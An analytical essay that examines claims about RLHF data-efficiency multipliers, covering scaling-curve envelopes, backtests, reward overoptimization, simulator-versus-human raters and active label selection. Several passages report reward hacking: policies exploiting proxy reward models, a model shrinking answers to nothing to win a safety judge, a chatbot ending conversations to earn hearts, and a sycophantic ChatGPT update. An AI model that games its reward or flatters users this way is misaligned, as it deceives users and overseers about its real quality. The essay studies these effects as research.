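To find out how much the predictions of good fits can differ, Mlodozeniec and Frei calculate a certified prediction envelope, a band guaranteed to contain the prediction of every curve whose misfit is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Trying many curves can't give this guarantee, because it might miss an extreme one. Their method instead rules out whole regions of curves at once.

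The formula is first rewritten so that increasing any of its parameters raises the predicted loss at every data point. A box is a range of values for each parameter. Its lowest corner gives the lowest predictions of any curve in the box, and its highest corner gives the highest. If a data point lies outside the range of predictions at that point, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the range. Adding up these minimum misses gives a lower bound on the misfit of every curve in the box. If this bound is above the tolerance, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and checks each half. To find the top of the band, it works first on the box that could predict the highest loss at the target, and stops when every curve in that box fits well enough. It finds the bottom the same way, working first on the box that could predict the lowest loss.

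For a formula with three numbers, calculating each edge of the band at a given amount of compute takes less than a minute. With five numbers and tight tolerances, the calculation took too much computation, so the researchers used local search on the real data.

The guarantee covers only curves in the chosen family, and the true curve may not be one of them. In the synthetic example, the band at 300 times the largest compute runs from a loss of 0.12 to 0.24, but the true loss there is about 0.045. The data came from a power law with no floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. The fitted formula can only approximate this bend by adding a floor.

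### What carries over to a win-rate curve

The published win-rate formula has only two adjustable numbers, which avoids some of these problems. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms requires no search that could get stuck. The envelope is also easy to calculate, because only the line's height and slope can vary.

A tolerance of 1% above the best misfit is a natural choice for checking whether the search was good enough, but it has no fixed relation to the noise in the data. With five measured points, moving the exponent by one standard error raises the misfit by a third, so a 1% tolerance allows a move of only about a sixth of a standard error. On the earlier invented curve with five points, that move would change a 1,000-fold gain by less than a fifth in either direction. The band would be misleadingly narrow, because it would leave out most of the noise. A tolerance based on the standard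 errors of the win rates would reflect that noise better.

The large gaps that Mlodozeniec and Frei found don't carry over directly to win rates, because they depend on a free floor. The equivalent for a win rate is a free ceiling, and Asghari and colleagues fixed theirs at 1. Fixing the ceiling removes the trade-off between ceiling and speed and makes the envelope much narrower, but the narrowing comes from the assumption, not the data. If the ceiling is free, the envelope includes both the earlier invented offline curve with a ceiling of 0.90 and its near-twin with a ceiling of 1. The first curve never reaches a win rate of 0.91, so the envelope for the multiplier has no upper limit there.

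Anyone who fixes the ceiling could therefore calculate the envelope both with the ceiling at 1 and with it free. If the two envelopes are similar, fixing the ceiling matters little. The same comparison is worth making for the other candidate curve shapes. None of these envelopes would include random variation between training runs, because the calculation takes the measured points as given. Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge the same limit in their own data, where every point comes from a single run.

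### Testing the curve on data already in hand

A more direct check is backtesting, which means fitting the curve to the earlier measurements and seeing how well it predicts the latest ones. For offline RLHF, one would fit the formula to runs with, say, up to 20,000 labels and use it to predict the win rate at 200,000. The study by Lucas and colleagues is essentially a large collection of backtests.

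The miss is worth recording in labels as well as in percentage points. In labels, it is the ratio of 200,000 to the label count at which the fitted curve reaches the win rate measured at 200,000. For example, the invented curve with a ceiling of 0.90 has win rates of 0.626 at 2,000 labels, 0.727 at 20,000 and 0.791 at 200,000. A curve with a ceiling of 1 that passes through the first two points predicts 0.801 for the third, which is one percentage point too high. It reaches 0.791 at about 141,000 labels, so it underestimates the labels needed by a factor of 1.4.

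That miss is small, and with 1,000 test prompts it could easily be noise, but the same curve is useless over a longer distance. If the only problem were a slightly wrong exponent, the logarithm of the miss would grow in proportion to the number of tenfold steps, so the 3.7 steps from 200,000 to a billion would turn a factor of 1.4 into about 3.7. If the ceiling is wrong, the miss grows faster than that and eventually becomes infinite.

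Several backtests of different lengths are more useful than one because they show how the error grows as the curve is extended. A team could fit the curve to runs with up to 20,000 labels, predict the results at 40,000, 80,000 and 200,000, and plot the prediction error, measured in labels, against how far the curve was extended. If the error grows faster than a constant error in the exponent would cause, that suggests the curve has the wrong shape. More test prompts and repeated runs would make this pattern easier to distinguish from noise.

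One can also backtest the multiplier by fitting the offline curve only to runs with up to 20,000 labels, then extending it to estimate how many offline labels would match the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with 20,000. An estimate of 100,000 labels would mean a forecast gain of 5, and an estimate of 2 million would mean a gain of 100, compared with the gain of more than 10 found in the experiment. Asghari and colleagues could do this with their existing results if they tested offline RLHF at enough label counts up to 20,000.

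A backtest is only fair if the person fitting the curve makes every choice before looking at the hidden points. Otherwise, they may be tempted to try several formulas, starting points and weightings and keep whichever predicts the known answer. Registering the forecast in advance, as the Delphi team did, removes that temptation. With a preference simulator, researchers could run the next such test by recording the win rate that the curve predicts for offline RLHF at a million labels, then training the model.

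## Would the curve stay the same with far more labels or with human raters?

A backtest supports a projection only if the process that produced the measured points also produces the later ones. That process could change well before a billion labels, or as soon as human raters replace the simulator. The change would distort a multiplier most if it affected one method more than the other, since slowing both by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged.

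### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or overoptimization, begins when training pushes the policy so hard toward high rewards that the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes and its real quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a setup much like the one Asghari and colleagues later used. A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels, optimized a policy against a proxy, and tracked the policy's gold reward. As they optimized harder, the gold reward rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning it followed

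R = d(α − β ln d),

where *d* is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, α sets the early improvement and β controls how quickly hacking eats into it. The curve peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1, and its height there is β times *d*. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.4 when *d* is 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak out to 4.5 and raises it to 1.8.

With more labels, the policies likewise reached higher gold rewards and overoptimized less. But α and β changed less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the proxy, so the study gives no clean rule for how fast the peak rises. Aouad and colleagues try to supply one with their joint law for labels and divergence. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped a lot, but making four passes over the same labels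 didn't help at all.

Win rates can also peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fitted GPT-4-judged win rates for methods that tune the policy without a separate reward model. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

None of this necessarily makes a win-rate curve turn down as labels increase. Asghari and colleagues keep the best copy of the policy from each offline run, so their offline curve roughly tracks each run's peak win rate, which rises with more labels. A downturn is a greater risk in online RLHF because labels and optimization increase together. But online RLHF can also counter it better, since fresh labels can correct the reward model wherever the policy has started to exploit it.

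Gao and colleagues worked out what that defence might be worth. Suppose the policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln *k*. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank from round to round and the improvement began to level off after three rounds, roughly as a logarithm would. Asghari and colleagues' online methods update the reward model 3,125 times in a full run. Gao and colleagues expected their formula to fail at some number of rounds, and nobody knows whether 3,125 is past that number.

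### Does more data stop helping?

The best-known pessimistic result comes from Hou, Du and colleagues (2024). In *Does RLHF Scale?*, they tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts and tested it during training. The model's reward rose steadily, but its scores on most reasoning tests, such as mathematics and programming, improved quickly at first and then hardly at all.

The experiment was narrower than Asghari and colleagues' use of it suggests. It added only prompts, and a fixed reward model scored the answers, so no new labels were added during training. When Hou and colleagues trained the reward model on more data, it kept getting better at picking good answers, though that test used mathematics problems labeled for correctness, not preferences. The plateau shows how much a policy can learn from one reward model, so it is weak evidence about a curve where each point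 uses a reward model trained on more labels than the last.

Another argument for extrapolating is that online methods scale differently because they collect labels on the current policy's responses. This is plausible, and the measured curves support it up to 200,000 labels. Beyond that, the nearest evidence comes from reward models trained on millions of pairs.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. They measured the usual Bradley–Terry penalty on several kinds of test:

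| Test | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic answers | improved as a power law at all model sizes |
| Picking the objectively correct answer | improved consistently only in the largest model |
| Matching the subjective choices of people or GPT-4 | soon levelled off or got worse |

The bottom row is the closest to a win rate and the most discouraging. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model and some of the judges came to treat style differently. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer and on only 57% of the others. This bias slowly faded, while some of the judges went on favoring long answers. Correcting the scores for style made the largest model look better than the middle-sized one, but more training pairs still didn't help.

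The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 ready-made answers to each prompt, and had a language model judge the picks on two standard tests. For the 72-billion-parameter model, performance on Alpaca Eval was best after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told that answers should be concise, it kept improving until about 10 million. The point at which more labels stopped helping differed by a factor of about 17 between the two tests, so a win-rate curve depends on the judge as well as the training method.

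Another surprise came late in the largest run, when the training penalty suddenly dropped after about 12.6 million pairs. A smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million would not have predicted the drop.

Asghari and colleagues avoid the conflict over style because the same simulator provides the labels and judges the results. Their curve could therefore keep rising where the *WorldPM* curves went flat. With people, the labels would match the later judgments less closely, particularly if the raters who label the training pairs aren't the users who judge the answers.

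Label quality matters at this scale too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million unchecked pairs from public collections to its training data, and its reward model did not improve. When human raters, language models and the paper's own reward models checked the pairs, more data kept helping. About 290,000 of the checked pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

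How carefully the human raters judged each pair of answers made a large difference. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average test score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels from raters with guidelines, search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. The fitted formula treats both kinds of label the same.

In a simulation, the billionth label is as good as the first. With human raters, a billion labels at 57 seconds each would take about 16 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 8,000 people. Keeping that many people to a strict protocol would be very hard.

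### Running out of prompts

If a billion offline labels had to come from the existing 200,000 prompts, the 5,000 labels on each prompt would overlap in what they teach. Survey statisticians have a correction for a similar problem, where people in the same household give similar answers. If *m* labels on a prompt have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent labels. The correction is meant for estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to training a reward model, but the effect is dramatic:

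| Correlation between labels on the same prompt | What a billion labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion |
| 0.001 | 170 million |
| 0.01 | 20 million |
| 0.1 | 2 million |

A million labels, at five per prompt, would lose much less of their value. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 700,000 independent labels. A fixed pool of prompts therefore limits offline RLHF far more than information-directed exploration, and would push the multiplier above 1,000 or make it undefined. That increase would be little evidence for exploration, since it would come from offline RLHF running out of prompts.

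Hou and colleagues similarly found that, for a given amount of reward-model data, more questions worked better than more solutions to each question.

A popular chatbot can supply plenty of new prompts, but useful ones may be harder to find. In the live test described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), each of three versions of a model answered at least a million prompts. However, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance dropped noticeably when the researchers used 20% or 50% of their newly collected training data instead of 10%. They attribute the drop to a shortage of high-quality prompts.

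### The size of the policy

A nine-billion-parameter policy can't learn everything that a much larger simulator rewards, which puts another ceiling on the win rate. Both methods tune the same policy and may share this ceiling, so it casts less doubt on the multiplier than a ceiling specific to offline RLHF would.

A larger policy might also gain less, because larger policies start out better and have less room to improve. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues found that RLHF improved average reasoning scores by 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter policy also gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though both peaked at almost the same divergence.

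If offline and online training both gain less on a larger policy, the multiplier, which is a ratio of labels, could stay the same, or grow if the comparison curve is flatter. Only runs at several policy sizes could show whether it changes.

### From a simulator to people

The strongest evidence that simulated results carry over to people comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which trained models with several methods on simulated labels and again on 10,000 human labels. Simulated judges evaluated the first set of models and human judges evaluated the second. Across eleven methods and models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when counting only the models trained for the study.

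That is reassuring about the ranking of the methods, but less so about the size of the gap between them. A method that needs a tenth as many labels as the alternative in a simulator, but half as many with human raters, would rank first both times.

In the same study, two human raters chose the same answer only 66% of the time. If every pair of answers divided people to the same degree, the split would be 78–22. A tuned model that is clearly better than the baseline should divide raters less, but where tastes differ, no answer can please everyone, which lowers the maximum win rate.

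Purely random errors are the easy case. Dubois and colleagues imitated human inconsistency by flipping a quarter of their simulated labels. A 70% preference then shows up as 60%, half as far from an even split, so it takes about four times as many labels to detect. If this happens to both methods, both curves shift to the right by a factor of four, and the multiplier at any win rate is unchanged. The 1,000-fold gain would occur at four million labels instead of one million.

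However, the errors may not affect the two methods equally. Some of the pairs that information-directed exploration selects may be hard for people as well as for the reward model. Suppose raters get 10% of random pairs wrong but 20% of the selected ones. By the same arithmetic, each selected label loses almost half its value relative to a random one, and a tenfold gain falls to about 5.6-fold.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. When language models sorted texts into categories, they disagreed most, both with people and with each other, on the texts that divided people. But the opposite could also happen, because two random answers often mean the same thing, which leaves a rater guessing, while the pairs that Asghari and colleagues give as examples of informative ones clearly differ in content.

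Dubois and colleagues found another problem with consistent raters. When they used a single GPT-4 prompt as the rater, it agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other. But its labels varied too little, and experiments with it gave a misleading picture of overoptimization. They had to combine 13 different simulated raters and add the random flips to get closer to human behavior. Asghari and colleagues' simulator adds random variation to its choices, but always around the same underlying reward, so it doesn't include raters with different tastes.

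### How well do models match people?

More recent studies often find that language models agree with people surprisingly well. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56% of the time, barely above chance, while a model agreed with the majority 72% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a model matched the majority on 81% of 400 pairs of replies to people with dementia, though agreement among the human raters was only moderate.

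Matching a majority is easier than matching one person, because a vote removes some of the individual noise. In the persuasiveness study, the average person was in the majority 65% of the time, so the fair gap is 7 points, not 16. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of texts about software, makes a similar objection that when people disagree, comparing a model with their pooled label often makes the model look as good as a person or better.

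Models also agree with each other more than people do. *TaP* (2025) reports a rate above 90%, so a second language model is not a very independent check on the first. Gao and colleagues saw a related risk in their own setup. Reward models may be so similar to each other that results from a simulated rater don't carry over to human raters. If a reward model can imitate another model more easily than it can imitate people, simulated win-rate curves will rise too fast.

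### Raters who tire and change their minds

People also make errors that don't average out. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracks three people labeling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 by the last batches, and agreement between them fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. Fatigue is a natural explanation, though the sample is tiny and the texts themselves may have changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a reward model could learn such shifts along with the preferences and pass them to the policy.

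In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that some labels don't record a preference at all. A rater with no opinion must still choose an answer, and two raters may take "helpful" to mean different things. Removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the target can depend on who does the rating, though the remaining raters aren't necessarily right. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for questions about values, but accept that people probably have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

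A bigger pile of labels doesn't cure errors of this kind. A method that learns faster will just reach the distorted target sooner.

### When the rater is also the judge

Asghari and colleagues treat the simulator's judgments as correct by definition. If it overrates confident or long answers, a policy that learns to write them gets a higher win rate, and an efficient method may learn this with fewer labels. Part of the tenfold gain could come from learning the simulator's quirks quickly, and the win rates can't show how much. Gao and colleagues list the same limitation. They can use their gold model to detect when a policy exploits the proxy, but not when the labels fail to reflect what people want.

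In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages users would mark with a heart, then tuned a chatbot to earn more hearts. In the live product, hearts increased in line with the predictions, but the version tuned most strongly for hearts also began ending conversations for no reason.

OpenAI had a worse result in April 2025, when it updated ChatGPT using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. The model became sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In both cases, the policy learned to exploit the reward even though feedback from real users was plentiful.

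Asghari and colleagues could check part of this without collecting human training labels. People could directly compare the two policies behind the tenfold figure, which the simulator rates equal, on the 1,000 test prompts. At $1.30 a judgment, this would cost $1,300 and give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If people clearly preferred the offline policy, at least part of the tenfold gain would be specific to the simulator.

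## Do other experiments find that choosing labels carefully saves so many?

Other experiments report savings that range from about tenfold to nothing. Much of the spread comes from the choice of baseline. For their headline figure, Asghari and colleagues compared careful selection with offline RLHF, so the gain also includes the benefit of training online. Most other teams used online RLHF with random pairs as the baseline, which comes closer to isolating the benefit of selection.

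### A tenfold saving with a fixed policy

Dwaracherla and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, kept the policy fixed in their 2024 study and used labels only to train a reward model. For each prompt, the small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and a selection rule chose two of them for a preference simulator to compare. To measure the win rate, they took the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 100 and had the simulator compare it with an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

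They tested four selection rules:

- Passive sampling takes two random answers.
- Boltzmann exploration favors answers with a high estimated reward.
- Infomax chooses pairs the way information-directed exploration later did, but with ten reward heads instead of 100.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes the answer that it scores highest, then does the same with another random draw to get the second answer. Labels therefore go mostly to answers that might be the best.

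Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting labels on answers already known to be poor.

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggested that the saving could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. However, all their curves appeared to level off within the experiment, and multipliers are unreliable near a plateau. The researchers attributed the plateau to the reward model's small size. The model also trained only on the latest 3,200 labels at any time, which may have limited its performance.

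### Gains of two to five times

Asghari and colleagues credit earlier work with gains of 2 to 5 times. They include the 2024 study in that work, but its tenfold saving is outside the range. Two other papers they cite match the ends of the range better.

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tuned models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model as the judge. Their method, SEA, chooses the first answer by Thompson sampling and the second to make the outcome as uncertain as possible. It needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online training with random pairs.

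Selection accounts for only part of that gain. SEA also uses its reward heads to label extra pairs, without an annotator, and trains the policy on those labels. When Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the smallest model, selection helped by itself and the extra labels helped further.

They also tested an older selection rule, active preference learning (APL). It saved many labels on the smallest model but made almost no difference on the largest. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the judge, the model learned quickly at first with APL, but randomly chosen pairs eventually gave better results.

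The same study may explain why infomax worked for Asghari and colleagues after doing poorly in 2024. When Liu and colleagues updated the policy during training, choosing the most uncertain pair beat double Thompson sampling. They attribute this to double Thompson sampling's tendency to compare two similarly good answers, which teaches the policy little. Another possible reason is that an improving policy writes fewer poor answers, so infomax wastes fewer labels on them.

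At the lower end of the range, Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, roughly halved the number of labels. Their method goes through 62,000 stored answer pairs and asks for a label only when the policy's own prediction is uncertain. Otherwise it trains on the prediction, called a pseudo-label. These are the average scores on six standard tests:

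| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| All pairs, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| All pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Selection with pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Selection without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

The saving looks less impressive next to the second row, because ordinary training had already made nearly all its progress by 35,700 labels. Almost any method could have skipped the rest. Selection without pseudo-labels used more than 35,700 labels and did slightly worse than ordinary training had at that point, so the gain in this experiment came from the pseudo-labels. The new method's whole lead over ordinary training also came from one test, TruthfulQA. On the other five tests, it averaged 0.3 points lower.

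### No consistent gain over random pairs

The most negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which tests selection in online DPO. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, tunes a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It calculates an implied reward from the policy itself:

implied reward = β ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model).

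The number β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model. DPO adjusts the policy with the same loss that other methods use to fit a reward model. Ji and colleagues used DPO on stored pairs, while the online version collects labels on the current policy's answers.

The experiment covers four policies with up to seven billion parameters and six judges, including three versions of GPT-5. Each run had a budget of 10,000 preference pairs, and the researchers repeated each run three times. The selection rule, a form of APL, first takes the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable. From these it takes the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Here is how often each approach had the higher average win rate:

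| Task | Random pairs higher | Selected pairs higher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 1 |
| General instructions | 6 | 3 |

With 10,000 labels, a modest saving would be hard to see. If the exponent is 0.1 and the win rate is 0.6, a method that halves the labels needed would raise the win rate by less than 3 percentage points. Many of the averages varied by several points between runs, so three runs could easily miss a gain of that size. But a missed gain can't explain the results with GPT-5 judges, where random pairs did better in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points.

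Selection also lengthened each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy from 9 seconds to 181. The delay matters a lot when machine labels are nearly free, but less with human raters. At $5 an hour for the processor, the extra three minutes would cost about 24 cents, less than the usual price of one human label.

More worryingly, some policies had win rates above 0.9 while losing more than 10 points on standard tests of general ability. In one run, a Gemma model's answers shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, yet its win rate rose above 0.7. The judge was a reward model trained for safety, and an empty answer is harmless. A data-efficiency multiplier calculated from such a win-rate curve would be worthless.

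Selection sometimes prevented these collapses. On the harmlessness task with the weakest judge, Gemma lost an average of 12 points of general ability with random pairs and less than half a point with selected ones. But with the same judge on general instructions, a Llama model lost an average of 9 points with selected pairs and gained 1 with random ones. Each average covers only three runs, so a single collapse can produce a difference this large.

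### Why the results differ

The selection rules differ more than their descriptions suggest. *Random Is Hard to Beat* calls its rule uncertainty-based, but the rule's second step picks pairs with a large gap in implied reward, whose outcomes the policy predicts most confidently. Ji and colleagues instead ask for labels where the gap is small. Information-directed exploration looks for pairs on which reward heads disagree, but DPO has no reward heads.

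The best rule also seems to depend on what the labels will train. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares rules for building preference datasets and reports that double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice, because although it found good answers, the two in each pair were too similar in quality. Rules that selected pairs with large quality differences did better. Yet one method that was excellent for tuning a policy directly did much worse than random pairs at training a reward model. A reward model may learn little from a pair whose outcome it could already predict, even if the clear contrast shows a policy which way to move.

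These are the main comparisons side by side:

| Study | Comparison method | Policy updated? | Saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | random pairs | no | about 10 times |
| Liu and colleagues | online training, random pairs | yes | 2 to 5 times |
| Ji and colleagues | labeling every stored pair | yes | about 2 times |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | online DPO, random pairs | yes | no consistent saving |
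| Asghari and colleagues | offline RLHF | yes | more than 10 times |

The number of labels also matters. If the published figures are right and the gain follows their power law, information-directed exploration would be only about 4 times as efficient as offline RLHF at 10,000 labels. Choosing labels carefully would account for only part of that gain, so a null result at 10,000 labels isn't strong evidence against a larger gain at 200,000.

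The findings can therefore all be true. Selection can help a method with a good reward model and a suitable rule, yet not help online DPO with a different rule. But the negative results make it unsafe to assume that selection will help in a new setting.

### Splitting the tenfold gain

Asghari and colleagues plot four curves, which makes it possible to separate the contribution of selection from the rest. At a given win rate, the two gains multiply:

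total gain = (offline labels / online labels) × (online labels / information-directed labels).

Here "online" means online RLHF with random pairs. To find the two factors, one draws a horizontal line at the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000 labels and reads off where the other curves cross it. The text gives the crossing only for information-directed exploration, at just under 20,000 labels. Here is what different crossings for online RLHF would imply, rounding that figure to 20,000:

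| Labels online RLHF would need | Gain from training online | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 30,000 | 6.7 | 1.5 |

The curve for online RLHF lies between the other two, so both factors are greater than 1. If selection reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 2 to 5, as SEA did for Liu and colleagues, then moving from offline to online RLHF also reduced it by a factor of about 2 to 5. The second factor includes the effects of the affirmative nudge and the other changes that came with online training.

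A team that already trains online with random pairs should expect only the gain from selection. For a team that still trains offline, how much each change adds depends on which one it makes first, because selection might help more or less when the answers come from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues didn't test that combination, but the 2024 study suggests that selection can help a lot even when the policy never changes.

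### Can selection change the exponent?

The projected gain grows from 10 to 1,000 only if the new method's exponent is more than twice that of offline RLHF. Choosing better pairs probably can't account for much of that growth, because there is a limit to how many labels it can save.

For each prompt, information-directed exploration chooses one of 120 possible pairs. A version of online RLHF could instead label a random pair for each prompt, then discard the label unless information-directed exploration would have chosen the same pair. On average it would keep one label in 120, and the labels it kept would be just like those that information-directed exploration collects. With 120 times as many prompts and labels, it would therefore produce an equally good policy.

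So selection among sixteen answers can't reduce the labels needed by more than a factor of 120 compared with random pairs, as long as the random method uses its labels at least as well as this wasteful one. The gain from selection could still grow over the measured range, but it can't grow forever, so the two exponents must eventually be equal. If the total gain did reach 1,000-fold, at least a factor of 8 would have to come from training online. Comparing more answers would raise the limit, since 100 answers, as in the 2024 study, form 4,950 pairs.

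Classical active learning, which studies how a learner should choose examples to label, allows larger savings because the learner can often choose any example. Suppose we want to find the length at which a rater starts to call a summary too long. If the rater never makes mistakes, we can halve the remaining range with each label by testing its midpoint. Twenty labels narrow the range to about a millionth of its original width. Narrowing it that far with random lengths would take about a million labels.

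Noise greatly reduces this advantage if the rater becomes less sure near the boundary. Let δ be the distance from the boundary, and suppose the rater's chance of being right exceeds one-half by an amount proportional to δ^a. Telling which side of the boundary a length is on then takes about δ^(−2a) labels. A learner that chooses its examples can put nearly all its labels at the right distance. With random examples, only a share δ of the labels lands that close, so the total rises to about δ^(−2a−1). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error therefore falls with exponent 1/(2a) for chosen examples and 1/(2a + 1) for random ones. The ratio of the exponents is

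r = 1 + 1/(2a).

The last column applies each ratio to a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels:

| *a* | Exponent, random | Exponent, chosen | *r* | Gain at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 27 |

Selection can therefore change the exponent in principle, and the size of the change depends on the noise. The Bradley–Terry model resembles the middle row, because when the reward gap is small, the preference probability differs from one-half in proportion to the gap. If the rater is equally reliable at every length, say 90% accurate, repeating each question a few times removes most of the noise and restores the very large saving.

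In other problems, careful selection changes the number of labels needed only by a constant factor. Suppose the learner has to estimate a fixed number of reward gaps and every label is noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap estimated from *n* labels on one pair has a standard error of at least about 2/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels, however well the learner divides them among the pairs.

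The example about summary length also gives the learner more freedom than Asghari and colleagues' algorithm has. Their prompts arrive in random order, and the algorithm chooses only between answers to the current prompt. Choosing the prompts too, which they list as future work, could raise the limit on how many labels selection can save.

Ji and colleagues prove a more optimistic result for a simplified version of RLHF. Their algorithm needs a number of labels that grows roughly as (d/Δ)², where *d* is the number of features that determine the reward and Δ is the smallest reward gap between a best answer and any worse one. This number doesn't depend on how many prompts arrive, so the algorithm can eventually stop collecting labels. But the proof requires Δ to be above zero and known in advance. A prompt can have many answers of almost equal quality, so Δ could be tiny, and a gap ten times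 smaller raises the bound a hundredfold. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also derives a label requirement that depends on the difficulty of the problem, whereas earlier designs mainly had worst-case guarantees.

### Why the gap to offline RLHF could keep growing

Online training has no fixed limit like the factor of 120, because the starting model may almost never write the answers that a better policy would give. Suppose the current policy's answers are as good as the best 1% of the starting model's. Two random answers from the starting model would both be that good on about one prompt in 10,000, so offline RLHF would get about 20 such pairs from 200,000 prompts. If the policy improved to the level of the best 0.1%, the chance would fall to one in a million, and offline RLHF would probably get none. Online RLHF gets such pairs routinely once its policy reaches that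 level.

This is the best argument for a growing gain, but it supports online training more than selection and doesn't establish how fast the gain grows. A reward model can learn from ordinary answers that correct arithmetic and clear writing are good, then recognize a better answer than any in its training data. The better it generalizes, the less the missing pairs hurt offline RLHF.

Recent theoretical work also finds that offline data can be too narrow, but that online training doesn't guarantee good exploration. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that random sampling from the current policy is inefficient when it rarely produces good answers. Their method gives extra weight to kinds of comparison that past labels have covered poorly. Their analysis assumes that the reward is a linear function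 of known features and that the sampled pairs keep covering every direction in feature space. The second assumption may fail in the cases where exploration is hardest.

A badly designed exploration rule can also waste labels. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good answer and two bad ones. An existing algorithm favors the bad answers because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain. But it then compares the bad answers with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With at least 16% probability, the policy stays far from the best one for about ½e^(R/β) rounds, where *R* is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty. If *R* is 1, that is about 11,000 rounds when β is 0.1 and more than 240 million when β is 0.05.

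Information-directed exploration should avoid this trap if the good answer is among its sixteen samples, because it compares the pair whose ranking is most uncertain. If the policy has almost stopped producing the good answer, the samples probably won't include it, so the algorithm can't choose it.

Large reward differences cause a related problem. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* argues that earlier online algorithms, with or without active exploration, need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that is 7 points worse wins about once in 1,100 comparisons. Nearly every label gives the same result, so telling a gap of 7 from a gap of 9 takes a great many labels. The paper's algorithm reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial.

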